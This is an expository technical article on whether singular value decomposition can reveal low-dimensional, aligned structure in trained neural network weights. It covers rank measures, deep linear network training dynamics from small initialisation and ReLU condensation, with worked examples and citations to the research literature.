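# Rank-one, aligned weights from small initialisation, and whether singular values can reveal low-dimensional structure in trained AI models

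## The idea, and the mathematics it needs

A neural network computes with matrices of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result. Those entries are the layer's neurons. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks, has often started by asking what makes each individual neuron active. This approach works badly when a computation is spread across many neurons. For example, a classifier that sorts photographs by overall brightness may make slight use of every pixel and of hundreds of neurons. No single neuron is then responsible for detecting brightness, even though the whole computation depends on only one direction in the space of inputs.

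The singular value decomposition (SVD) finds directions of this kind. It writes a matrix as a sum of pieces, each with one input direction, one output direction and a strength, called the singular value. One reason to try it on trained weights is the theoretical result that some networks starting from very small weights first grow layers with a single dominant piece, with each layer's output direction matching the next layer's input direction. If larger networks keep some of that pattern, a few pieces with large singular values and directions that line up across layers might reveal a simple solution that isn't visible in any single neuron.

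Yunis, Patel and colleagues come closest to stating this proposal in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights* (2024). They recommend watching the rank of the weights "when one does not know what to look for in the weights", and add that it may eventually be possible to interpret a network through its top singular directions. Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue more broadly in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that a theory of training could be used to test interpretability researchers' assumptions, including that features correspond to directions.

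### One matrix, taken apart

A layer with two inputs and three neurons might have a weight matrix W with the rows (2, 1), (4, 2) and (−2, −1). For an input (x₁, x₂), the neurons produce 2x₁ + x₂, 4x₁ + 2x₂ and −2x₁ − x₂. Every row is a multiple of (2, 1), so the outputs depend only on the single number 2x₁ + x₂, which the neurons carry in the proportions 1, 2, −1. Someone recording them would see three active neurons, two rising together while the other falls, though all three carry the same number. The input (1, −2) leaves all three at zero.

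The SVD makes this explicit. For any matrix,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The v's are input directions and the u's are output directions, all of length one. The v's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the u's. The singular values σ are never negative and are listed from largest to smallest. An input along vᵢ comes out along uᵢ, with its length multiplied by σᵢ. In the example, v₁ is (2, 1)/√5, u₁ is (1, 2, −1)/√6, and σ₁ is √5 × √6 = √30, about 5.48. The other singular value is zero.

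*An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation of Large Models* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2026) restates two standard facts. First, keeping only the r largest pieces of W gives its best rank-r approximation, with a squared error equal to the sum of the squared singular values left out. Second, when several singular values are equal, their individual vectors are not unique, because any rotation within the space they span works equally well. Anyone who interprets one of these vectors is therefore partly interpreting an arbitrary choice made by the software.

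### Counting directions

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, so the example has rank one. This count is nearly useless for trained weights. Changing the last entry from −1 to −0.9 raises the rank to two, although the layer behaves almost as before. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024) call the rank ill-posed for this reason in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*. Two measures that are less sensitive to small changes are used instead.

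The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It equals 1 for a rank-one matrix and never exceeds the rank. *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) describes it as a measure of how collinear the rows and columns are, and the three rows above are fully collinear.

Dividing the singular values by their sum gives proportions pᵢ. Roy and Vetterli's *The Effective Rank* (2007) defines the effective rank as the exponential of the entropy of these proportions, exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ). It lies between 1 and the rank, and equals the rank only when all nonzero singular values are equal. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) applies this definition to language-model weights. Yunis and colleagues and *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) use the same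 name for the entropy itself, without the exponential. An effective rank of 5 therefore means five directions under the first definition and about 148 under the second.

| Matrix | Rank | Stable rank | Effective rank (exponential) | Entropy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The example with −0.9 as last entry | 2 | 1.0002 | 1.08 | 0.08 |
| Ten singular values, each half the one before | 10 | 1.33 | 3.97 | 1.38 |
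| One singular value of 10 and ten of 1 | 11 | 1.1 | 6.32 | 1.84 |
| Eleven equal singular values | 11 | 11 | 11 | 2.40 |

The matrix in the fourth row has one dominant direction and ten weaker ones of equal strength. Its stable rank is only 1.1 because squaring the singular values makes the weaker directions count for very little, so someone looking for hidden structure could miss them. Ipsen and Saibaba use a matrix of this kind to show that deleting a column can raise the stable rank. Removing the dominant column here raises it from 1.1 to 10. They also show that multiplying by an invertible matrix can push the stable rank to its minimum or maximum. Rescaling a layer's inputs may therefore change the stable rank even when the neighbouring layer undoes the rescaling exactly and the network computes the same thing.

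Yunis and colleagues also divide the entropy by the rank R to compare layers. A matrix with R equal singular values then has a normalised entropy of (log R)/R, which is 0.22 for R = 11 but only 0.012 for R = 512. This measure works for tracking one layer through training, but between layers of different sizes it reflects differences in width as well as structure.

### Alignment between layers

A large singular value in one layer affects the output only if the next layer responds to the corresponding output direction. If the layer above feeds a single neuron with weights (1, 2, −1), that neuron receives 6(2x₁ + x₂), because all three contributions have the same sign. If the weights are (1, 0, 1) instead, the contributions of the first and third neurons cancel, and the neuron receives zero for every input.

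Alignment measures this agreement. For two leading directions, it is the absolute cosine |u₁ · v₁′|, where u₁ is the first layer's leading output direction and v₁′ is the next layer's leading input direction. It is 1 for the neuron with weights (1, 2, −1) and 0 for the one with (1, 0, 1). A neuron that copies only the middle entry, with weights (0, 1, 0), has alignment 0.82. We take the absolute value because the SVD doesn't determine the signs of u and v, since flipping both leaves W unchanged.

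Sets of several directions can be compared in more than one way. Yunis and colleagues compute the absolute cosine for every pair of an output direction and an input direction, then plot the diagonal, which pairs the strongest output direction with the strongest input direction, the second with the second, and so on. The diagonal misses a match between, say, the second output direction and the first input direction. Subspace overlap avoids this by taking the top r directions on each side, summing the squared cosines over all pairs and dividing by r. The result is 1 when the two sets span the same space and 0 when the spaces are perpendicular, and it does not depend on how the SVD orders or rotates vectors of equal strength.

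Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, proved that training can make weights both rank-one and aligned. They studied networks with one output and no activation functions, trained on two classes that a flat boundary can separate. As training continues indefinitely, each weight matrix, divided by its norm, approaches a rank-one matrix uvᵀ, and the cosine between neighbouring layers approaches 1. They remark that such layers do not "waste norm", meaning that no weight goes into components that cancel when the layers are multiplied together. Their theorem describes the end of training, but small starting weights can produce a similar pattern near the beginning.

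### Deep linear networks, and lazy and rich training

A deep linear network has several weight matrices and no activation functions, so it computes f(x) = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x. A single matrix could compute the same function, but deep linear networks are interesting because the adjustment to each layer during training depends on all the others. The loss measures how far the outputs are from their targets on the training data, and gradient descent lowers it in small steps. Gradient flow is the idealised version with infinitely small steps, dW/dt = −∇L(W), where L is the loss. Theorists prefer it because it keeps certain quantities exactly constant.

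The initialisation scale is the typical size of the random starting weights. Its effect compounds with depth. If four layers each shrink their input to at most a tenth of its size, together they shrink it to at most a ten-thousandth. Small initialisation means that the product of the layers' weight matrices, and so the network's output, starts near zero.

*Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) showed for a family of simple linear networks that changing this scale moves training between two regimes. In the lazy regime, which the paper calls the kernel regime, each weight barely moves, but the many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. The network then behaves like a linear approximation of itself around its starting point. In the rich regime, the weights and the hidden activity change substantially and adapt to the task.

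Simon and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a network of 200 hidden neurons that learns to imitate a network with three, on inputs with two coordinates. A multiplier on the output serves as the scale. With a multiplier of 0.1, the neurons' weights grow and gather around the three directions of the imitated network. With a multiplier of 30, the loss also falls, but the weights stay almost where they began. An SVD of the weights would be useful only for the first network, because the second network's weights are still mostly their random initial values.

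Rich training requires small starting outputs, according to the tutorial *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (2024). Small outputs are not sufficient, since both *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) and *Get rich quick* (2024) report that unequal sizes between layers can make training lazy even when the overall scale is small. The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) traces a five-layer linear network initialised near zero, which acquires its singular values one at a time, largest first, with each staying fixed afterwards. The survey's comparison with an initialisation further from zero suggests that the preference for low rank occurs when neighbouring layers start nearly balanced, rather than being a general property of linear networks.

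### Three things called low-dimensional

Papers describe weight matrices, weight changes and learned functions as "low-dimensional" or "low-rank". A weight change is the trained weights minus a reference, either the initial weights or the model before fine-tuning. A function is low-dimensional when its output depends on few input directions. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives a precise test: the function has rank r if its gradients at all inputs lie in one r-dimensional space. *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index Models* (2023) calls the number of input directions a function depends on its index rank. It also notes that these directions may differ from those in which the data vary most, so principal component analysis of the data may not find them.

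A layer's weights and the change they undergo in training can have very different ranks. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large models, adds a low-rank matrix, the product of two thin matrices, to frozen weights. Balzano and colleagues point out that the sum will generally still have full rank. Conversely, if a layer starts as the 100-by-100 identity matrix and ends with rank one, the change has rank at least 99. When the starting weights are close to zero, the final weights and the change are nearly equal, which is one reason the theory is simpler in that case.

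Full-rank weights can produce a low-dimensional function. For example, if the first layer is the identity on 100 inputs and the next layer picks out the first entry, the first matrix has full rank but the function depends on only one direction. Every deep linear network with a single output depends on only one direction, whatever the ranks of its layers. If training doubled the identity matrix in this example, the change in the weights would also have full rank, and the output would still depend only on the first input.

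In the other direction, if the first weight matrix has rank r and the input has no other route into the network, the output depends on at most r input directions. *Learning Deep ReLU Networks Is Fixed-Parameter Tractable* (2020) notes a case of this for networks whose first matrix has fewer rows than columns. Both conditions matter. Transformers, the architecture of current language models, add a layer's input back to its output, so the input bypasses any low-rank matrix. A low-rank matrix in a later layer also doesn't limit how many input directions the output depends on. For example, if a network replaces the negative entries of a 100-entry input with zero and then sums the entries, the summing step is a matrix with one row, and hence rank one, but the result depends on all 100 directions. Nor does a low-rank change to the weights ensure low-dimensional dependence, since a model that uses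 every input will usually still do so after a rank-one adapter is added.

A rank-one first layer does not guarantee a simple function. The *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) describes a network whose neurons all share one input direction and differ only in their thresholds. The output of such a network can vary in a complicated way along that direction.

Training may make a network's weights reflect its function more closely than algebra requires. The neural feature ansatz is the hypothesis that W₁ᵀW₁, built from the first layer's weights, is proportional to a power of the average gradient outer product, a matrix that records which input directions change the output. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) reports correlations above 0.97 between W₁ᵀW₁ and the gradient matrix on four classification tasks with photographs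 of faces, and closer agreement for networks whose weights start near zero. This supports reading the strongest directions of a first layer as directions the function uses, but it is much weaker evidence about the weak directions, which hardly affect a correlation taken over the whole matrix.

Two phenomena with similar names concern activations, not weights. *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021) analyses rank collapse, in which attention layers stacked without other components make the representations of all tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) more and more alike with depth. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) documents neural collapse, in which, late in training, the last-layer features of each class move closer to their average and the class averages spread out symmetrically.

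## Why small starting weights produce rank-one, aligned layers

Alignment and rank-one structure have separate causes. Gradient flow preserves a certain difference between neighbouring layers, so if that difference starts near zero, the layers must align as they grow. Strong directions grow faster than weak ones, so a single direction can dominate for part of training, which makes the weights close to rank one. Layers can therefore be aligned at any rank, and can stay aligned after the rank-one stage ends.

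### What gradient flow keeps constant

Take two neighbouring weight matrices in a deep linear network, A and then B, so that B acts on the output of A. Write Q for the product of all layers before A and P for the product of all layers after B. The whole network computes W = PBAQ. If G is the negative gradient of the loss with respect to W, the chain rule gives the movement of both layers:

dA/dt = BᵀPᵀGQᵀ and dB/dt = PᵀGQᵀAᵀ

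Multiplying dA/dt by Aᵀ on the right gives BᵀPᵀGQᵀAᵀ. Multiplying dB/dt by Bᵀ on the left gives the same matrix. The sum of this matrix and its transpose is the rate of change of AAᵀ, and also the rate of change of BᵀB, so

BᵀB − AAᵀ = constant.

For each pair of neurons between the layers, AAᵀ, the output Gram matrix of the earlier layer, contains the inner product of their incoming weights. BᵀB, the input Gram matrix of the later layer, contains the inner product of their outgoing weights. The derivation works for any differentiable loss and any data. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) traces the simplest case to a symmetry. If a neuron has incoming weight a and outgoing weight b, multiplying a by some number and dividing b by the same number leaves the output unchanged. The resulting conserved quantity is a² − b².

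A network is balanced when the constant is zero for every pair of neighbours, so that AAᵀ and BᵀB are the same matrix. The eigenvectors of AAᵀ are the output directions of A, and those of BᵀB are the input directions of B. The eigenvalues are the squared singular values of A and B respectively. Balanced neighbours therefore have the same nonzero singular values, and each output direction of A is an input direction of B with the same singular value. If the network has a single output, its last matrix has one row and thus rank one, so balance means every earlier layer also has rank one. With several outputs, balance still makes the directions match but doesn't make the rank small.

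Small random weights are only approximately balanced. If every layer starts with singular values around 0.001, the Gram matrices and the difference between them are of order 10⁻⁶, and the layers start with no particular alignment. The difference stays at that size while the layers grow, so once the leading singular values reach 1, it is about a millionth of their squares.

*Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* makes this precise for the singular values. If the imbalance has size at most δ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), then matching squared singular values in neighbouring layers differ by at most δ. For networks with one output, Ji and Telgarsky also bound the directions. They compute a number D from the starting weights alone, by adding up the imbalances between neighbours and the difference in squared norm between the largest layer and the last.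 The squared cosine between A's leading output direction and B's leading input direction is then at least

1 − (D + ‖A₀‖² + ‖B₀‖²) / ‖B‖²

Here ‖ ‖ is the largest singular value and the subscript 0 marks the starting weights. If the numerator is 0.0001 and B's largest singular value has grown to 1, the squared cosine is at least 0.9999. The same lemma implies that a layer with largest singular value σ₁ has a stable rank of at most 1 + D/σ₁². Anyone who has kept the starting weights of such a network can therefore calculate how large its layers must become before they are guaranteed to be nearly rank-one and aligned.

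### How fast each direction grows

Balance doesn't explain why one direction comes first. To explain this, Saxe and colleagues consider whitened inputs, which are transformed so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. With squared error, the training data then affect learning only through one matrix C, which contains the correlations between inputs and outputs. Apart from a constant, the loss is half the squared distance between W and C. Each rank-one piece of C is called a mode, and its singular value is the network's target strength T for that mode.

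Suppose the network starts balanced, with directions that already match those of C. Each of the N layers then carries a given mode with the same singular value a, and their product carries it with strength s = aᴺ. The gradient for one layer's a is the product of the other N − 1 factors times the remaining error, so da/dt = a^(N−1)(T − s). Since ds/dt = N a^(N−1) da/dt, the strength of the mode obeys

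ds/dt = N s^(2−2/N) (T − s).

For N = 1, which is ordinary linear regression, the power of s drops out, so every mode that starts at zero completes the same fraction of its growth at the same time. With two or more layers, a mode's growth rate also depends on its current strength. A mode near zero grows slowly even though its error is large, then speeds up and levels off as it approaches T.

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, proved that growth depends on the same power of s for a much wider class of losses, with the component of G along the mode's directions replacing T − s. They also showed that the singular vectors of W can stay constant only when they match those of the gradient.

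While s is still tiny, T − s is nearly equal to T, and integrating the growth law gives the time a mode needs to escape from a starting strength s₀:

- for two layers, t ≈ ln(T/s₀) / (2T)
- for three or more layers, t ≈ 1 / ((N − 2) T s₀^(1−2/N))

The escape time grows with the logarithm of 1/s₀ in a two-layer network and with a power of 1/s₀ in deeper ones. The table shows how long a mode with target strength 2 takes to reach half that strength. Dividing these times by the learning rate gives the approximate number of gradient-descent steps.

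| Starting strength s₀ | Two layers | Three layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 | 10.4 | 24.9 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.6 | 49.7 | 250 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 4.8 | 232 | 2,500 |

Making the starting strength a hundred times smaller adds about 1.15 units of time to the two-layer network's training, but it makes the four-layer network ten times slower. Saxe and colleagues concluded that fast training of very deep networks requires large starting strengths. However, larger starting strengths move a network away from the conditions that produce a clear rank-one stage.

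The growth law assumes that the weights start out aligned with the data, but random weights don't. Saxe and colleagues tested the law on a task with 32 orthogonal inputs, each paired with 1,000 output features generated from a branching tree. Linear networks with small random starting weights followed the predicted curves fairly closely, with some delay because the modes interfere with one another at first. A network with a smooth activation function behaved similarly on this task, though Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the problem.

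### Two modes followed to the end

A two-layer network with target strengths 2 and 1 shows how much the starting scale matters. For two layers the growth law has an exact solution,

s(t) = T e^(2Tt) / (e^(2Tt) − 1 + T/s₀),

and each layer's singular values are the square roots of the mode strengths. In the table, both modes start at the same strength.

| | Start at 10⁻⁶ | Start at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
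| Time when the stronger mode reaches 1, half its target | 3.63 | 0.74 |
| Weaker mode at that time | 0.0014 | 0.33 |
| Ratio of each layer's two singular values at that time | 27 | 1.75 |
| Stable rank of each layer at that time | 1.001 | 1.33 |
| Weaker mode when the stronger one reaches 1.9 | 0.006 | 0.68 |
| Time when the weaker mode reaches half its target | 6.91 | 1.10 |
| Ratio of each layer's singular values at the end | 1.41 | 1.41 |
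| Stable rank of each layer at the end | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With the smaller starting weights, each layer is almost exactly rank one when the stronger mode is halfway to its target. The loss begins at 2.5, falls to about 0.5, stays there for a while and then falls to zero as the weaker mode grows. With the larger starting weights, the modes grow almost together and the loss has no plateau. Both runs end with the same two singular values in each layer, so someone who saw only the final weights could not tell which run had passed through a rank-one stage.

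The gap between the stronger and weaker modes is wider in deeper networks. In a three-layer network that also starts at 10⁻⁶, the weaker mode has reached only about 8 × 10⁻⁶ when the stronger one is halfway to its target. The two modes' singular values within each layer then differ by a factor of about 50.

The stronger mode comes first here because both modes start at the same strength. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* gives a balanced example in which unequal starting strengths change this order. By the growth law, the weaker mode in the two-layer network would have to start about 700 times stronger than the other to reach half its target first. In the three-layer network, eight times is enough. An early dominant direction in a deep network may therefore result partly from chance in the starting weights, as well as from its importance for the task.

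### When low rank lasts

The plateau in the example lies near a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, conjectured that gradient descent from very small starting weights passes a sequence of saddles, and that the rank of the network's linear map is higher at each saddle than at the last, until the network fits the data. They proved this for the path between the first two saddles and supported the rest with numerical experiments.

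Their paper also indicates what counts as small. If the weights of a wide network have variance w^(−γ), where w is the width, the network starts near a saddle when γ is above 1, and near a solution and far from any saddle when γ is below 1. A common rule sets the variance to one divided by the number of incoming connections, which gives γ = 1 for the hidden layers. This is exactly on the boundary, so ordinary initialisation is not clearly small in this sense.

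According to *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025), the sequence ends when the solution near one saddle is complex enough to fit the training data, because the loss then drops to zero and training stops. Otherwise training moves on to a less sparse solution, which in a fully connected linear network means one of higher rank. Rank one is therefore usually a passing stage, though it lasts in three situations.

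Layers end up with rank one most simply when the target itself has rank one, as every target with a single output does. They can also be nearly rank one if training stops before the next mode has grown. In the two-mode example starting from 10⁻⁶, stopping at time 5 would leave the stronger mode almost complete and the weaker one at about 0.02.

In the remaining case, the data don't determine every direction, so a low-rank solution can fit them perfectly. Arora and colleagues studied this with matrix completion, in which a network is trained on some entries of a matrix and predicts the rest. The true matrices were 100 by 100 with rank 5 or 10. Every layer was 100 neurons wide, so the architecture did not limit the rank. With few training entries, networks of three or four layers predicted the missing ones much more accurately than two-layer networks did. With many training entries, networks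 of every depth recovered the true matrix.

Arora and colleagues compared these solutions with the matrix that fits the visible entries and has the smallest sum of singular values. Minimising this sum is a standard way to favour low rank. When few entries were visible, the networks found solutions with a larger sum but a lower effective rank, and the difference was greater for deeper networks. Reducing the starting scale below 10⁻³ changed the two-layer results but had no observable effect at three or four layers. This may be because, under the growth law, the weaker modes in deeper networks barely grow before the stronger ones become large, so starting smaller has little further effect on them.

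Within the linear theory, these experiments give the best support for examining finished weights. In them, low rank lasts to the end of training because many solutions fit the data and small starting weights favour the simpler ones. When the data determine the whole map, the final rank reflects the target and can't be used to infer the starting scale. Simon and colleagues also list noise from small training batches and penalties on large weights as influences on this preference for low rank, alongside small starting weights and depth.

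### Directions settle before the loss falls

Random starting weights don't point along the modes of the data, but early training turns them towards the strongest modes. At first the network's output is negligible compared with the target, so on whitened data G is nearly equal to C. For a two-layer network this gives dA/dt ≈ BᵀC and dB/dt ≈ CAᵀ. The part of each layer that lies along a mode with target strength T grows like e^(Tt), and the corresponding part of the product grows like e^(2Tt). The strongest modes therefore soon outgrow everything else in the random start.

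How quickly they do so depends on the gaps between target strengths, not on the starting scale. But the loss falls only once the product is large, which takes longer from a smaller start. In the two-mode example starting from 10⁻⁶, the stronger mode is 55 times as large as the weaker one at time 2, when the loss has fallen by only a quarter of one percent.

Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, named this effect silent alignment. They describe it using the network's tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on one input changes the output for another. With small starting weights and whitened data, the kernel reaches its final directions while it is still small and before the loss has fallen much. After that, it mostly grows in overall size. They derived the effect for fully connected linear networks and observed it in experiments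 on a wider class of networks.

*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) works out both stages exactly for large two-layer networks on whitened data. One layer starts at zero and the other is a random matrix with equal singular values, whose size depends on a small number ρ. As ρ approaches zero, the singular directions of the product align with those of C in a time that doesn't depend on ρ. The loss and the singular values stay at their starting level during this stage and change only later, at times proportional to ln(1/ρ).

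At time c ln(1/ρ), a network with enough hidden neurons has recovered the modes with target strength above 1/(2c) (the paper writes s for c) and none of the weaker ones. This formula agrees with the two-mode example. For ρ = 10⁻⁶, ln(1/ρ) is 13.8, so the threshold falls to 2 at time 3.5 and to 1 at time 6.9. In the exact solution, the modes were halfway to their targets at times 3.63 and 6.91.

The strongest directions in the training data appear first, so stopping training at a given moment limits the rank of the network. Martin and colleagues point out that this helps predictions on new data only if those directions reflect a real signal and not sampling noise.

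The threshold becomes perfectly sharp only in the limit as the starting weights approach zero. Martin and colleagues used ρ = 10⁻⁴⁰ in a simulation that shows the threshold moving through the singular values, which gives the nonzero layer starting singular values of about 10⁻²⁰. Practical networks start with far larger weights, so their transition between learned and unlearned modes should be much more gradual.

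According to the paper, the loss falls in steps when there are a few well-separated modes, but the steps merge into a smooth decline as the network grows and the target strengths fill a continuous range. A smooth loss curve is therefore compatible with learning one mode after another. Such a network may have no rank-one stage, because many modes of nearly equal strength emerge together.

Closely spaced modes also align more slowly. For a network of fixed size, Martin and colleagues showed that the squared error in the subspace spanned by the leading k directions shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2gt), where g is the difference between the target strengths of modes k and k+1. This factor falls to about 1 percent by time 2.3 if g is 1, but not until time 230 if g is 0.01. When the strengths form a continuous range with no gap at the cutoff, the guaranteed bound on the error shrinks only in proportion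 to 1/t.

Real data are rarely whitened. Martin and colleagues note that correlations among inputs barely affect the equations while the weights are tiny, and suggest that early alignment should survive without whitening. Atanasov and colleagues, however, found that unwhitened data can weaken silent alignment.

These findings are compatible. Early in training, the weights align with the input–output correlations C. If the inputs have covariance Σ, the best linear map is CΣ⁻¹, whose singular directions generally differ from those of C. The network may therefore still have to turn its directions later, while the loss is falling. In that case, the directions found on the first plateau are not the ones the network finally uses.

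### Rank one without a small start

Ji and Telgarsky prove that single-output networks develop the same pattern for a different reason. Their theorem assumes separable data, on which the loss keeps falling as the network's predictions become more confident, so no finite weights minimise it and every layer grows without limit. Because the imbalance between layers stays constant, it becomes negligible in comparison, even if it is large. The starting weights don't have to be small, as long as they give a nonzero gradient and a loss no higher than that of a network whose output is always zero.

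Alignment depends on the ratio of the imbalance to the size of the layers. Starting with small weights keeps the imbalance small, and training indefinitely makes the layers large. If D is 1, for example, the bound guarantees a stable rank of at most 1.01 only once a layer's largest singular value has reached 10, which may never happen in a classifier that stops training early. The layers have rank one because the network has a single output, so the theorem gives no reason to expect rank-one layers in a network with many outputs.

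For the usual logistic loss, and under a mild condition on the data, the theorem also shows that the first layer's leading input direction converges to the one that separates the classes with the widest margin (the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples). This is a rare case in which theory predicts both that a dominant singular direction will appear and what it will mean.

### Several outputs and unbalanced starts

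With several outputs, layers can remain aligned while their shared directions turn. In *On Alignment in Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Radhakrishnan, Nichani and colleagues (2020) studied when training preserves a stricter form of alignment, in which the hidden layers' singular vectors also stay fixed. For networks of at least three square layers trained with squared error, they found that this is possible only if the input directions of C are also principal directions of the inputs. Whitened data always meet this condition because every direction is a principal direction. Tasks where the network must reproduce its input also meet it. Ordinary classification with many classes generally does not, and training did not preserve alignment in their experiments on such tasks. With a single output, for any data the network can fit perfectly, there are starting weights from which training preserves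 alignment.

This result is consistent with the argument from balance. Under gradient flow, an exactly balanced network stays aligned whatever the data, but its directions may turn together. So even if the layers are well aligned each time someone inspects the network during training, their directions may still be changing.

*Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* shows that layers can start perfectly aligned but lose their alignment during training if they are not balanced. The imbalance BᵀB − AAᵀ stays constant during training. For the layers to stay aligned, their shared directions must remain eigenvectors of this matrix, which generally prevents them from turning towards the data. This constraint disappears if the imbalance is zero or a multiple of the identity matrix, because every direction is then an eigenvector. The imbalance of Martin and colleagues' starting weights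 is a multiple of the identity.

When singular values are nearly equal, the singular vectors of adjacent layers can fail to match even if the imbalance is small. The survey compares two five-layer networks, both with an imbalance of 0.04. The vectors approximately matched in the network whose neighbouring target strengths differed by 1.5, but not in the one whose strengths came in pairs only 0.1 apart. In the second network, alignment improved as the network learned the first member of each pair and worsened as it learned the other. Each pair of vectors still spanned a space nearly perpendicular to the rest, so the mismatch was between individual vectors within that space.

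The derivation fails for convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image. Their weights can't all change independently, so the two matrix products that were equal for A and B may no longer be equal. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved that the full layer matrices cannot align in linear convolutional networks when the training set is large compared with the number of free weights in a layer.

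Large starting weights can hide a simple solution. In the survey's comparison, the product of the layers' weights reached the same four singular values from both a small and a large start. With the small start, each layer ended with four large singular values, and the directions of neighbouring layers moved towards agreement. With the large start, the network learned all four modes at once, individual layers could keep additional singular values of similar size, and the directions showed no clear sign of aligning. Decomposing the layers one at a time would make the network with the large start look more complicated, although both networks compute the same linear map.

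## Whether the result survives activation functions and attention

Neighbouring layers of a deep linear network align because gradient flow keeps every entry of BᵀB − AAᵀ constant. Most networks apply an activation function between A and B, which changes what training conserves. With ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, only the diagonal entries stay constant. Neighbouring layers can then grow from tiny weights without sharing singular directions. Small starting weights still lead many of these networks to simple solutions, but those solutions aren't always low-rank.

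### What ReLU conserves

A ReLU neuron can still be rescaled like a linear one, but only by a positive factor. Gradient flow therefore keeps ‖b‖² − ‖a‖² constant for each neuron, where a is its vector of incoming weights, b is its vector of outgoing weights, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. These differences form the diagonal of BᵀB − AAᵀ. In a linear network, A can also mix the neurons by any invertible matrix if B undoes the mixing, and this larger symmetry keeps the off-diagonal entries constant too. ReLU breaks the larger symmetry because adding two signals before removing negative values gives a different result from adding them afterwards.

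Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, give a formula for how fast any entry changes. For neurons i and j, the rate is the average over the training data of

ξᵢ(σ′(zᵢ)zⱼ − σ(zⱼ)) + ξⱼ(σ′(zⱼ)zᵢ − σ(zᵢ)).

Here σ is the activation function, zᵢ is the input to neuron i, and ξᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to that neuron's output. The proof covers smooth activations, but the same calculation works for ReLU wherever no input is exactly zero. In a linear network both brackets are zero. With ReLU they are zero whenever the two neurons are both active or both inactive, so the entry changes only on examples that activate exactly one of them. Two neurons therefore keep the balance found in linear networks only if they are always active on the same examples.

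*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* gives an example of a small network in which alignment fails completely. Its first layer has two inputs and four neurons, with incoming weights (½, 0), (0, ½), (−½, 0) and (0, −½). One neuron in the next layer combines their outputs with weights (½, −½, ½, −½). Every first-layer neuron has incoming and outgoing weights of length ½, so each is exactly balanced. The first layer's output directions are (1, 0, −1, 0)/√2 and (0, 1, 0, −1)/√2. Both are perpendicular to the next layer's input direction, so the alignment and the product of the two weight matrices are both zero. But with ReLUs between the layers, all four neurons contribute to the second-layer neuron's input, which is (|x₁| − |x₂|)/4. The linear test for alignment would therefore wrongly suggest that the first layer has no effect on the second.

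### Condensation

When their weights are near zero, ReLU neurons tend to turn towards a few shared directions. In *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2025) use "condensation" to mean that neurons in the same layer gather into groups with similar outputs. They credit Maennel and colleagues (2018) with showing that, as the starting weights and the learning rate approach zero, the neurons of a two-layer ReLU network align with a discrete set of directions before the loss falls.

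A network with one output, f(x) = Σ bᵢ max(0, aᵢ·x), shows why. While the output is still negligible, squared error gives

daᵢ/dt ≈ bᵢ × (the sum of yx over the examples with aᵢ·x > 0, divided by the number of all examples),

where y is the target. The vector in brackets depends on the neuron only through the set of examples that activate it. Neurons that respond to the same examples, and whose outgoing weights have the same sign, therefore turn towards the same vector. Two ReLU neurons with the same direction act as one, because their contributions differ only by a constant factor.

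If all the neurons in a first layer lie along k directions, its weight matrix has rank at most k, so strong condensation will show up in an SVD. But the rank can be much lower than the number of groups. Neurons along v and −v form two groups that can together compute |v·x|, although the matrix has rank one. Xu and colleagues' overview describes a network with one input and 100 hidden neurons, whose weights start with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁴. During training the neurons gather into a few directions, and the number of directions grows. Each neuron has only one weight and one bias, so the matrix has rank at most two even with the biases included. Cosine similarities between the neurons' incoming weights reveal the groups, but the singular values don't show how many there are.

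The activation function also affects the number of groups. Early in training from small weights, the overview's tanh network has one pair of opposite directions, and a network with the activation x·tanh(x) has two pairs.

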